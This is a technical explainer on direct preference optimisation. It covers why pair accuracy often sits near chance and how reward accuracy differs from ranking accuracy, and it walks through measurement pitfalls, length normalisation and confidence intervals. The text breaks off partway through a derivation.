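# Why direct preference optimisation can score near chance on preference pairs, and what refusal rates and log-probability margins show

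## What direct preference optimisation trains and what pair accuracy counts

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on comparisons between responses. Each training example is a prompt with two responses, one of them labelled as better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler way to achieve the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF first trains a separate model to score responses, then uses reinforcement learning to make the language model produce responses that score well. DPO replaces both stages with a single loss function, computed directly on the pairs. Developers still use DPO. Nathan Lambert, in *Lecture 6* of his course on post-training, lists Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 among the 2025 models with a DPO stage, though he considers DPO a way to get a good model, not the best one.

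After this training, a model often gives the better response a higher probability than the worse one in only about half of the pairs, which is less than one would expect. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, found that most of the preference-tuned models they examined ordered fewer than 60% of pairs correctly on common datasets.

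Two different measures are called accuracy. Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model gives the better response the higher probability. Reward accuracy is the share of pairs in which training increased the probability of the better response relative to the worse one, whichever response the model favoured before. Ranking accuracy near 50% is common, even after a training run that worked as designed. Reward accuracy near 50% is unusual on pairs that resemble the training data, because the DPO loss acts directly on this change in relative probability, so it needs a different explanation.

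### Preference pairs and the probability of a response

In a preference pair, the better response is called the chosen response and the worse one the rejected response. The usual notation is $x$ for the prompt, $y_w$ for the chosen response ("winning") and $y_l$ for the rejected one ("losing").

Preference labels can come from people or from models. Rafailov and colleagues used human judgments of summaries of Reddit posts, and a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic with 170,000 dialogues, each ending in two candidate replies and a human preference between them. For a controlled test, they sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings of film reviews, made six pairs from each set of four, and labelled the pairs with a sentiment classifier. In some of the experiments in *SimPO*, a paper on a variant of DPO, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) sampled five responses per prompt, scored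 them with another model, and kept the highest-scoring as chosen and the lowest-scoring as rejected. In all of these cases the label records only which response ranked higher, so the DPO loss does not distinguish a pair in which one response is far better from a pair in which the two are nearly equal.

A language model generates text one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time, and it gives every possible next token a probability. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum:

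$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{|y|} \log \pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

Here $\pi$ is the model, $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response and $y_{<i}$ is the tokens before the $i$-th. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and a difference of 1 nat is a factor of about 2.72 in probability. A response of 100 tokens, each with a probability of about 0.3, has a log-probability of about −120. Longer responses tend to have lower sums because they have more terms. Meng and colleagues therefore divide the sum by the number of tokens and compare averages, which can rank two responses differently. Lambert points out in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of his RLHF textbook, that DPO itself uses the sum.

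DPO uses two models. The policy, $\pi_\theta$, is the language model being trained. The reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is a frozen copy of the model from before preference training. It has usually been through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses. No such model was available for the Anthropic dialogues, so Rafailov and colleagues made one by fine-tuning a base model on only the chosen responses.

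For either model, the log-probability margin of a pair is the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one:

$$m_\theta = \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x), \qquad m_{\text{ref}} = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)$$

### The Bradley-Terry model and the RLHF objective

To learn from labels that record only an order, one needs an assumption about how the labels arise. DPO takes over the one that RLHF commonly makes, the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. It supposes that every response has a hidden score, or reward, $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of a rater preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends on the difference between the scores:

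$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 0.8 gives 69%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change the probability, and the derivation of DPO will use this.

In RLHF an explicit reward model supplies the scores. It is typically a language model with an additional output layer that produces a single number, and its developers train it by minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the pairs. The second stage then looks for a policy that earns high reward without moving far from the reference model:

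$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The second term is a penalty equal to β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of the policy $\pi$ from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. This divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses drawn from the policy; it is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and without a penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

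### From the objective to the DPO loss

For any fixed reward function this maximisation has an exact solution, and it needs no reinforcement learning to find. Define a new distribution by multiplying each of the reference model's probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaling so that the results sum to one:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

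Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big(\log Z(x) + \log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

Substituting this expression for $r$ into the objective cancels the $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ terms and leaves $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second reaches its maximum of zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy.

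As it stands the formula is of little practical use, because $Z(x)$, the partition function, is a sum over every possible response. But the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same for both, so it cancels. The probability of a preference then depends on the two language models alone. Rafailov and colleagues put the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$ and maximise the likelihood of the labels, which gives the DPO loss:

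$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\hat r_\theta(x,y)$ stands for $\beta \log \big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$, the implicit reward, which replaces the explicit reward model's score. It is positive when a response is more probable under the trained model than under the reference model, and negative when it is less probable. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) describes the partition function $Z(x)$ as an offset that keeps rewards calibrated. Because $Z(x)$ cancels, the pairs carry no information about that offset. Implicit rewards can order two responses to the same prompt, but a higher value on one prompt than on another does not mean that the first response is better.

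The equivalence with RLHF holds at the optimum, assuming the preference labels follow the Bradley-Terry model and the policy can represent any distribution over responses. Actual training stops well before that point. Chen and colleagues found that the best checkpoints of their own DPO runs were far from the theoretical optimum, so how the loss changes the policy during training matters at least as much as the optimum itself.

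The gradient shows what happens at each step. For a single pair, the update raises $\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$ and lowers $\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$, with a strength proportional to

$$\beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)$$

where $\hat r_\theta$ is the implicit reward. The σ factor starts at 0.5 for every pair, since all implicit rewards are zero while the policy and the reference model are identical. It shrinks as the chosen response's implicit reward pulls ahead. Rafailov and colleagues found this weighting important. A baseline that simply raised one probability and lowered the other, with no such weight, produced summaries that broke down into a single word repeated over and over.

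### Two margins and two accuracies

The expression inside σ in the loss is the reward margin, which is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. Rearranging the logarithms relates it to the log-probability margins.

$$\text{reward margin} = \beta\,(m_\theta - m_{\text{ref}})$$

So the reward margin is β times the change in the log-probability margin since the reference model. Both accuracies are counts of signs:

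- Reward accuracy is the share of pairs with a positive reward margin, which means $m_\theta > m_{\text{ref}}$.
- Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs with a positive log-probability margin, which means $m_\theta > 0$.

Reward accuracy counts the pairs whose margin improved. Ranking accuracy counts the pairs whose margin is above zero, whatever its history. (The definition in Chen and colleagues also counts exact ties as correct, which rarely matters for whole responses.)

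In an example with β = 0.1, the reference model gives the chosen response in a pair a log-probability of −120 and the rejected response −100. After some training, the policy gives them −118 and −106.

| | Chosen response | Rejected response | Chosen minus rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability, reference model | −120 | −100 | −20 |
| Log-probability, policy | −118 | −106 | −12 |
| Change | +2 | −6 | +8 |
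| Implicit reward (change × 0.1) | 0.2 | −0.6 | 0.8 |

The reward margin is 0.8, and the loss on the pair has fallen from 0.693 (the logarithm of 2) at the start of training to $-\log \sigma(0.8) = 0.371$. The chosen response has become more probable and the rejected one less probable, so the pair counts as correct for reward accuracy. It still counts as wrong for ranking accuracy, because the rejected response remains more probable than the chosen one. The reference model made it about 485 million times as probable ($e^{20}$), and the policy has cut that factor to about 163,000 ($e^{12}$).

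The log-probability margin would have to gain 12 more nats for the order to change, which would bring the reward margin to 2.0 and the loss to 0.127. The update weakens as the margin grows because the σ factor in the gradient shrinks. It has already dropped from 0.5 to 0.31 and would be 0.12 when the order changed. This factor depends on how much the margin has improved over the reference model's, so it falls even while the policy still gives the rejected response the higher probability.

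The reverse can happen if the labels are swapped, so that the response with −100 under the reference model and −106 under the policy is now the chosen one. The log-probability margin then falls from +20 to +12, and the loss rises to 1.171. The pair is still correct under ranking accuracy because the margin is positive, but it is wrong under reward accuracy because the margin shrank. A model that ranked most pairs correctly before preference training could therefore keep a high ranking accuracy even if the training taught it nothing or did mild damage.

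Real data contain many pairs like the worked example. Meng and colleagues trained a model with DPO on UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. In almost half of the training pairs that the implicit reward ordered correctly, the policy gave the chosen response a lower average log-probability per token than the rejected one. They compared averages, while the table above uses sums, so their figure is not quite a ranking accuracy as defined here, but it shows the same kind of disagreement. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) also reports that in DPO the order by reward and the order by likelihood often disagree.

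β does not enter into either accuracy, since multiplying by a positive number never changes a sign. It does set the scale of the reward margin. With β = 0.5, which Rafailov and colleagues used for summarisation in place of their default of 0.1, the same four log-probabilities give a reward margin of 4.0 and a loss of 0.018. A larger β therefore brings the loss close to zero after a smaller shift in probability, and this is how it holds the policy near the reference model. It also means that reward margins from runs with different β cannot be compared until one has divided each by its β.

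### What the loss guarantees, and what training logs report

The mean loss sets a lower bound on reward accuracy. A pair with a reward margin of zero or less has a loss of at least 0.693, and no pair has a loss below zero, so the mean loss is at least 0.693 times the share of wrongly ordered pairs. A mean loss of 0.2 therefore implies a reward accuracy of at least 71% on the same pairs, while a mean loss of 0.68, as in the first steps of a run, implies only that it is at least about 2%. Bounding ranking accuracy also requires the reference model's margins. At β = 0.1, a pair with a reference margin of −20 needs a loss of 0.127 or less to be ranked correctly, and a pair with a reference margin of −60 needs a loss of about 0.002 or less.

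This is why a reward accuracy near 50% on familiar data is the more surprising of the two results. It means that training moved the margin the wrong way on about as many pairs as the right way, even though these are the kind of pairs whose margins it was supposed to widen. When Chen and colleagues followed 1,000 training pairs through a DPO run on Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, the reward margins grew steadily except on pairs that the model went from ranking correctly to ranking incorrectly. If a run shows no such growth, the likely things to check are the labels, the code that computes reward accuracy, and whether the model learned anything at all. The reference model's initial ranking is a likely cause of low ranking accuracy, but the reward accuracy calculation subtracts it out.

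Training software usually reports reward accuracy. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the documentation page for the DPO tool in the widely used TRL library, defines the logged value "rewards/accuracies" as the proportion of examples in which the chosen response has the higher implicit reward. The log also includes the unrelated "mean_token_accuracy", which measures how often the model's most probable next token matches the actual token in the chosen response, and the average log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. It does not include ranking accuracy, which has to be calculated by comparing the log-probabilities pair by pair. The two averages are not enough because the difference between them does not show how many pairs have a positive margin.

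Thinking Machines, an AI company with a training service called Tinker, uses the same convention in its DPO guide, where "accuracy" is the accuracy of the implicit reward model and "margin" is the average difference between chosen and rejected rewards. Such figures are worth checking by hand. The guide's sample log lists average rewards of 0.054 and 0.032, a difference of 0.021, but a margin of 0.002. Only the larger value fits the printed loss of 0.684, because a mean margin of 0.002 implies a mean loss of at least 0.692. A tenfold discrepancy like this does not change the sign of any margin, so it does not affect accuracy, but it would mislead anyone who used the margin to measure how far the model had moved.

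Chen and colleagues consider ranking accuracy the more important of the two in practice, because users receive text sampled from the policy itself and not from its ratio to the reference model. However, they do not recommend it as a measure of a model's quality, and the worked pair illustrates one reason for caution. At log-probabilities of −118 and −106, the policy will practically never generate either response word for word, so knowing which is more probable does not show what the model will write when given the prompt.

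Refusal rate and win rate are measured on responses the model generates itself. The refusal rate is the share of a stated set of prompts that the model declines to answer. The win rate is the share of prompts on which a judge, either a person or another language model, prefers the model's answer to a baseline's.

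## Ways the measurement itself produces a figure near 50%

An accuracy near 50% can come from the calculation alone. An untrained model scores 0%, 50% or 100% depending on how the code counts ties, and a fault in the set-up can keep accuracy near chance for a whole run.

### The first step and the counting of ties

The calculation is short. In the Python below, `logps` stands for the summed log-probabilities of the responses in a batch:

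```python
chosen_rewards = beta * (policy_chosen_logps - ref_chosen_logps)
rejected_rewards = beta * (policy_rejected_logps - ref_rejected_logps)
loss = -logsigmoid(chosen_rewards - rejected_rewards).mean()
accuracy = (chosen_rewards > rejected_rewards).float().mean()
```

The DPO loss in torchtune, a PyTorch fine-tuning library, follows this pattern. It returns the losses and both sets of rewards, so only the comparison in the last line remains to be computed.

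At step 0, the policy is identical to the reference model, so both rewards are zero for every pair and the loss is 0.693. The last line requires one reward to be strictly greater than the other, so it gives an accuracy of 0%. Accuracy would be 50% if ties received half credit, or 100% if they counted as correct, as Chen and colleagues count them for ranking accuracy.

TRL uses the strict comparison. Hugging Face's current documentation implies this with the words "higher than", and an older edition, *TRL documentation*, uses a ">" sign. LLaMA-Factory, another training toolkit, applies the same test to explicit reward models, as a copy of its code on Hugging Face shows. The choice hardly matters there because two scores from such a model are seldom exactly equal, whereas in DPO every pair starts as a tie.

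Rounding can break these ties. The same weights may give slightly different log-probabilities when the batch size or number format changes, and TRL has an option to calculate the reference model's values in advance with a different batch size. Even a tiny difference gives the margin a sign. If a share $t$ of the pairs still tie exactly and the rest are equally likely to have a positive or negative margin, a strict count gives $(1-t)/2$, which is 0% when all pairs tie, 30% when 40% of them do, and 50% when none do. Between 64 and 128, the 16-bit format bfloat16 can represent only multiples of 0.5, so a sum near −120 can be off by up to 0.25 nats if the code stores it in that format. In the ordinary 32-bit format, neighbouring values in that range are less than 0.00001 apart.

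A default TRL run does not report the step-0 figure, because it logs every ten steps and does not evaluate before training. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.algorithms.dpo* includes a setting for a validation pass at the start, which takes little compute. If the mean loss in that pass clearly differs from 0.693, the policy did not start from the reference model. The pass can also provide the reference model's ranking accuracy, since the two models are still the same.

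### Faults that keep margins at zero or randomise their signs

The training log is especially misleading when the reference model changes along with the policy. In Python, the line `ref_model = model` gives the same model a second name instead of copying it, so every update to the policy also updates the reference. Every reward margin then stays at zero, the loss at 0.693, and a strict count of positive margins at 0%. The model still changes, because the code treats the reference log-probabilities as constants when it computes the gradient, and each update pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down. The σ factor that should weaken these updates stays at 0.5, so this is in effect the unweighted baseline that Rafailov and colleagues saw degenerate into repeated words.

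TRL has several safeguards against a wrong reference model. If the user supplies none, the trainer uses the policy's initial state. The release notes *DPO important fixes* list a new error for users who pass both a reference model and adapter settings. An adapter is a small set of trainable weights added to a frozen model, and switching it off recovers the frozen model, so a separate reference is redundant. TRL's developers later added a check that the policy and the reference are different objects. This check is in two reinforcement-learning trainers and the trainer for Online DPO, a variant that generates new pairs during training.

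TRL also has an option, off by default, that updates the reference model during training. Every 512 steps, it replaces the reference weights with a mixture of 60% policy and 40% old reference. If log-probabilities change roughly in proportion to the weights, each replacement shrinks the reward margins to about 40% of their size without changing their signs. A mixture of 100% policy would reset the margins to zero, and an evaluation immediately afterwards would report 0% accuracy even if the model had learned well.

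Truncation can lower measured accuracy when it removes the part of the text in which two responses differ. By default, TRL keeps only the first 1,024 tokens of the combined prompt and response, so a 1,000-token prompt leaves room for 24 tokens of response. If both responses open with the same 24 tokens, they have the same log-probability under any model, so the margin is always zero. The model also learns nothing from the pair, because the update raises and lowers the same probability. Suppose this happens to 40% of pairs and the model gets 85% of the others right. If ties count as wrong, measured accuracy is 0.6 × 85% = 51%, close to chance.

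Comments from TRL's issue tracker, collected in Hugging Face's *trl metrics*, show how this behaviour arose. In January 2025, the maintainer Quentin Gallouédec quoted the code then in use, which cut the combined text from the right, and proposed letting users choose which end to keep. The current documentation again supports only keeping the start. Responses can become very short. One test in Hugging Face's *test dpo trainer*, a file of automated tests for TRL, limits both responses to a single token each. The two tokens differ in that test, but many real pairs begin with the same word.

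Chat templates are another source of error. A template adds markers showing where each speaker's turn begins and ends. TRL applies it automatically to datasets in conversational format, but not to plain text. The release notes *Major and breaking changes* include code for formatting a pair by hand. The code formats the prompt alone, then the prompt with the response, and removes the length of the first text from the start of the second. This works only if the second text begins with exactly the first. Otherwise the response loses its opening or gains stray markers.

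The same wrong cut usually affects both responses in a pair, so much of the error cancels in the margin. Training with one template and evaluating with another, or with none, is a larger risk. The margins then come from text in a format that the model did not see in preference training, so their signs may be less reliable, though the margins are unlikely to be exactly zero. Padding, the filler tokens that bring the texts in a batch to equal length, can also distort margins if the code includes it in the log-probability sums. *DPO important fixes* lists a correction to TRL's padding.

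Swapped labels need to affect about half of the pairs to bring accuracy to 50%. If a model's true accuracy is $a$ and a random share $f$ of the evaluation labels is the wrong way round, the measured accuracy is

$$a(1-f) + (1-a)f = \tfrac{1}{2} + \left(a - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)(1-2f)$$

If 30% of the evaluation labels are swapped, a model with a true accuracy of 85% scores 64%, and if half are swapped, it scores 50%. A script could swap half the labels if it randomises the order of the responses to prevent order effects but doesn't record which one was preferred. If all the evaluation labels are swapped, the same model scores 15%, which is easier to notice. If all the training labels are swapped as well, the model learns the opposite of what was intended but its accuracy looks excellent, and only reading some pairs or generated answers would reveal the error.

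Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, would add noise unrelated to preferences to the policy's log-probabilities. Early margins could then have nearly random signs until the learned changes exceeded the noise. TRL disables dropout by default in both the policy and reference models.

A learning rate that is too low for the number of steps leaves the model almost where it began. TRL's default for DPO is 0.000001, one-fiftieth of the default in the general training library it builds on. Hugging Face recommends about 0.00001 for adapters, ten times the DPO default. The usual optimiser moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, and TRL's default schedule reduces the rate steadily to zero. A run of 100 steps that starts at 0.000001 therefore moves a weight by about 0.00005 at most.

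If the weights are in bfloat16, many of these steps are lost to rounding. Near a weight of 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.00012 apart, so adding 0.000001 leaves the weight unchanged. When TRL loads a model by name, it uses the 32-bit format by default, which avoids the problem.

Reward accuracy can be high even when the average margin has barely moved. AlphaNeural's *dpo t5 3*, a model page with a training log, lists an accuracy of 85% after ten steps, with an average reward margin of 0.038 and the validation loss still at 0.675. Its reward margins and log-probabilities imply a β of 0.6, so the average log-probability margin had moved by only about 0.06 nats. WalkingLabs' tutorial *Training Metrics* presents a typical log with a similar average reward margin at step 5 (0.031) but an accuracy of 52%.

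Accuracy depends on the average reward margin relative to how much margins vary between pairs. If margins follow a normal distribution, an average of one standard deviation gives an accuracy of 84%, and an average of a twentieth of a standard deviation gives 52%. Accuracy near 50% with a loss just under 0.693 is therefore ordinary early in a run. If it persists, one possible cause is a learning rate that is too low. If the margins are exactly zero, the cause is more likely to be the reference model or truncation.

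### Length and its normalisation

Ranking accuracy has a further problem that affects correctly written code too, because summed log-probabilities favour short responses. At an average cost of 1 nat per token, a chosen response that is 20 tokens longer than the rejected one starts 20 nats behind, whatever its quality. The worked pair from earlier fits this description if the chosen response has 120 tokens and the rejected one 100:

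| | Chosen response (120 tokens) | Rejected response (100 tokens) | Chosen minus rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, reference model | −120 | −100 | −20 |
| Average per token, reference model | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0 |
| Sum, policy | −118 | −106 | −12 |
| Average per token, policy | −0.98 | −1.06 | +0.08 |

The policy still ranks the pair incorrectly on summed log-probabilities, but correctly on per-token averages. The reference model's averages were tied, so length accounts for the whole initial deficit in the sums.

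The AlphaNeural log may contain a real example. At step 10, the average log-probability was −26.0 for chosen responses and −5.3 for rejected ones. These figures must be sums over tokens, because even a random guess among 50,000 tokens has a log-probability of about −10.8 per token. The chosen responses averaged about 21 nats lower than the rejected ones, while reward accuracy was 85%. A difference in length could explain the gap, but the log does not record lengths.

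Reward accuracy subtracts the reference model's summed log-probabilities, which removes most but not all of the disadvantage for longer responses. Suppose the preferred response has 120 tokens and the rejected one has 100. If training lowers the log-probability of every token by 0.05 nats, the preferred response loses 6 nats and the rejected one loses 5. The pair then counts as wrong, even though the change per token was the same in both responses.

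TRL offers a version of the DPO loss with length normalisation, the per-token averaging of Meng and colleagues, and NVIDIA has a setting for averaged log-probabilities. Averaging can reverse the sign of a reward margin. Suppose a chosen response of 240 tokens loses 12 nats in training and a rejected response of 100 tokens loses 8. With sums, the chosen response has lost 4 nats more, so the margin is negative. With averages, it has lost 0.05 nats per token and the rejected one 0.08, so the margin is positive. Two reports of reward accuracy are therefore comparable only if both use sums or both use averages. TRL also has an intermediate setting that gives less weight to the tokens beyond the length of the shorter response, or ignores them entirely.

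One objection to length normalisation is that nobody samples from the normalised distribution. The average log-probability corresponds to the geometric mean of the token probabilities, but a model generates a response with a probability equal to their product. The geometric means are not probabilities of responses, because they can add up to more than 1. If a model gives each of 50,000 tokens the same probability, every response scores 1/50,000, and the scores of the 2.5 billion two-token responses alone add up to 50,000. One could rescale the scores into a distribution over responses up to some maximum length, but ordinary sampling would not draw from it. The summed log-probabilities are therefore the right measure of which of two texts users are more likely to receive word for word.

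That question has little practical value for long responses. The average better reflects how predictable the text is to the model, and beam search, which builds several candidate responses in parallel, commonly ranks them by a length-normalised score. However, the average is biased towards long stretches of formulaic or repetitive text, whose easily predicted tokens raise it without making the response better. Chen and colleagues score released models both ways, which is sensible because a large difference between the two results is a sign that length is affecting the ranking.

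### Sampling error and chance levels

Even a correct calculation gives an uncertain result on a small set of pairs. For an accuracy $p$ on $n$ independent pairs, the usual 95% interval is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Near 50%, the 95% confidence interval is about ±9.8 percentage points with 100 pairs and ±3.1 with 1,000. Narrowing it to ±1 point takes about 9,600 pairs. A result of 54% on 100 pairs is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 44% to 64%, so it cannot show whether the model is better than chance. Values in a training log can be noisier. With TRL's default batch of 8 pairs and a log entry every ten steps, each entry on a single processor covers at most 80 pairs, so the interval is at least ±11 points and a drop from 58% to 50% between two entries may be sampling noise.

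The formula assumes that pairs are independent, which is often untrue. In the film-review test of Rafailov and colleagues, for instance, each continuation appeared in three of the six pairs from its prompt. A set of 1,000 such pairs comes from only about 167 prompts. If all the pairs from a prompt tended to be right or wrong together, the interval would be close to ±7.6 points instead of ±3.1. Resampling whole prompts rather than single pairs gives a more accurate interval.

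Comparing two models on the same pairs is more precise than comparing them on separate samples. With 1,000 pairs each and accuracies near 50%, the difference in accuracy between models tested on separate samples has an interval of about ±4.4 points. When the models share the same pairs, only the pairs where they disagree affect the difference. If they disagree on 10% of the pairs, the interval is about ±2 points.

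The 50% chance level assumes a random guess between two responses with no ties. A model whose log-probabilities depended only on length would rank a pair correctly only when the chosen response was the shorter one. If chosen responses were longer in 60% of pairs, this model would rank 40% of pairs correctly, and a model at 50% would be doing better than the length-only model.

When a task has more than two responses, the chance level depends on how the task is scored. A random guess picks the best of four responses 25% of the time. A random ordering of all four is exactly right about 4% of the time, because there are 24 possible orders, so 50% accuracy on exact ordering would be twelve times the chance level. If accuracy is measured on the six pairs within each set instead, a random order scores 50% on average.

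## How the reference model's ranking errors survive training

Preference-tuned models often rank only about half of all pairs correctly, even when accuracy is calculated correctly on a large sample. Many of these errors are already present in the reference model. DPO starts from the reference model's log-probability margins and usually changes them too little to reverse the wrong rankings.

### Ranking accuracy before and after preference training

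Chen and colleagues measured the ranking accuracy of 14 open models, most of them released in 2023 or early 2024, on six preference datasets. One of the six, the AlpacaFarm validation set, contains the votes of four people on each pair. This allowed them to estimate the idealised ranking accuracy, which is the accuracy a model would reach if it optimised the DPO or RLHF objective perfectly on the true preferences. It depends on β, so they calculated it for five values from 0.01 to 10. Their results for four preference-tuned models, with the median idealised figure, were:

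| Model | Measured, summed log-probabilities | Idealised, summed | Measured, average per token | Idealised, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 42% | 99% | 54% | 98% |
| Tülu 2 DPO 7B | 42% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| Gemma 7B IT | 40% | 93% | 54% | 73% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 40% | 99% | 53% | 97% |

Zephyr and Tülu 2 were trained with DPO, while Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 2 Chat were trained with RLHF. The gap between their measured and idealised accuracy ranges from 19 to 59 percentage points.

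The same study includes the versions of Zephyr and Tülu 2 from before DPO, so one can compare each model with its own starting point. These are the accuracies on summed log-probabilities:

| Dataset | Zephyr before DPO | Zephyr after DPO | Tülu 2 before DPO | Tülu 2 after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's dialogues), test pairs | 46.2% | 46.5% | 46.7% | 46.1% |
| Stanford Human Preferences, test pairs | 23.5% | 23.4% | 23.4% | 23.4% |
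| Synthetic Instruct GPT-J Pairwise | 78.9% | 79.6% | 77.8% | 77.7% |
| AlpacaFarm | 41.5% | 42.1% | 41.9% | 42.1% |

No figure changed by more than 0.7 points. Individual pairs could have changed in both directions and offset each other in the totals, but DPO clearly did not make either model better at ranking these responses.

Unrelated models also score similarly. On the HH-RLHF test pairs, all 14 models scored between 45.5% and 46.7%, including GPT-2, a far smaller model from 2019. On Stanford Human Preferences, which consists of Reddit comments, they all scored between 23% and 25%. A property of the responses probably explains why models of such different quality agree this closely. Length is the obvious candidate, because chosen responses tend to be longer and each extra token lowers a response's summed log-probability. Averaging the log-probabilities per token raised the Reddit scores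 to between 41% and 45%.

The synthetic dataset is the exception to the poor results. Eleven of the 14 models ranked over 90% of its pairs correctly on per-token averages, including several base models with no preference training. A reference model can therefore start with mostly correct rankings if the pairs suit it. Results were worst on UltraFeedback, which has four responses per prompt. The models put all four in the right order at most 3.5% of the time, slightly less often than random ordering would.

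Chen and colleagues tried to repair the reference model with supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses, but found no significant gain in ranking accuracy across several base models. This did not surprise them, because a model that only imitates chosen responses never learns how they compare with the rejected ones. Chosen and rejected responses to the same prompt often share much of their style and vocabulary, so imitation can raise the probability of both.

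### How low the loss must fall to reverse a ranking

Suppose the reference model gives the rejected response a log-probability $c$ nats higher than the chosen one, so that $m_{\text{ref}} = -c$. The reward margin is then $\beta(m_\theta + c)$. The policy ranks the pair correctly when $m_\theta \geq 0$, which is the same as a reward margin of at least $\beta c$. Since the loss on the pair is $-\log\sigma$ of the reward margin, and falls as that margin rises, the ranking is correct if and only if

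$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(x,y_w,y_l) \leq -\log\sigma(\beta c)$$

This is Theorem 4.1 of Chen and colleagues. With β = 0.1, it gives the following thresholds. The last column is the σ factor that scales the gradient at the moment the ranking reverses.

| Reference error $c$ (nats) | Loss required | σ factor at reversal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.313 | 0.27 |
| 20 | 0.127 | 0.12 |
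| 50 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 |

An error of 50 nats is not extreme, since length alone can produce it when the chosen response is some 50 tokens longer than the rejected one. To reverse the ranking, training would have to continue until the update on that pair had shrunk to about 1% of its initial strength. A larger β lowers the required loss further, and at β = 0.5 an error of only 10 nats requires a loss of 0.0067.

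Real errors can be much larger. In one HH-RLHF conversation about VPN services, the user says they will look up reviews. The chosen reply is a long paragraph of advice, and the rejected reply is "You're welcome." Chen and colleagues' reference version of Pythia 2.8B gave the rejected reply a log-probability 457.6 nats higher than the chosen one. At β = 0.1, the loss on this pair would have to fall to about $10^{-20}$ before the model ranked the two replies correctly. Other pairs need hardly any change. In a conversation about the skills of a receptionist, the rejected reply's log-probability was only 0.45 nats higher.

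One of their printed examples, about twice-baked potatoes, is hard to believe. The reference model's log-probability for the chosen answer is reportedly 675.9 nats higher than for the rejected answer, which is a single short question. The rejected answer's tokens would need an average log-probability of about −75, compared with −10.8 for a random guess among 50,000 tokens. Either the figure or the printed text must be wrong, though Theorem 4.1 does not depend on this example.

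The reference model's confidence affects how hard its ranking errors are to correct. Kyunghyun Cho, a co-author of the ranking study, illustrates this in *Continued musing on DPO* with two reference models, one of which raises the other's probabilities to a power and rescales them. Both rank every pair identically, but their margins differ. If the power is 2, an error of 20 nats becomes 40, and at β = 0.1 the loss on that pair must fall below 0.018, rather than 0.127, before the ranking is corrected. Cho suggests giving the reference term its own coefficient so that developers can adjust its scale separately from β.

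Identity preference optimisation (IPO), a variant of DPO with a squared-error loss, can preserve these errors even when its loss reaches zero. The loss is zero when the log-probability margin has improved by exactly $1/(2\tau)$ nats, where $\tau$ is a setting. With $\tau = 0.1$ the target is an improvement of 5 nats, so a pair that starts 20 nats wrong is still 15 nats wrong at zero loss. Under DPO, a low enough loss on a pair always implies a correct ranking.

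### The ranking that perfect training would produce

If a share $\alpha$ of raters prefers the chosen response, and $z$ is the reward margin, the expected loss on the pair is

$$-\alpha\log\sigma(z) - (1-\alpha)\log\sigma(-z)$$

Its derivative with respect to $z$ is $\sigma(z) - \alpha$, so the minimum is where $\sigma(z) = \alpha$, or $z = \ln\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$. Substituting $z = \beta(m_\theta - m_{\text{ref}})$ gives the margin of the optimal policy:

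$$m^* = m_{\text{ref}} + \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

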